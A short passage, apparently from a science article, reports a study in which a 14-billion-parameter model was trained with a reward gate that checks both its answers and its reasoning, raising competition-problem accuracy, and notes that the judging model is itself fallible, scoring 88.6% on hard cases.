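Wang and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a stricter gate, which gave a reward only if both the answer and the reasoning passed. Compared with checking only the answer, this raised accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points on three sets of competition problems. But the stricter gate is a language model and can make mistakes. On deliberately difficult cases, the best model they tested correctly judged the answer and reasoning together 88.6% of the time.
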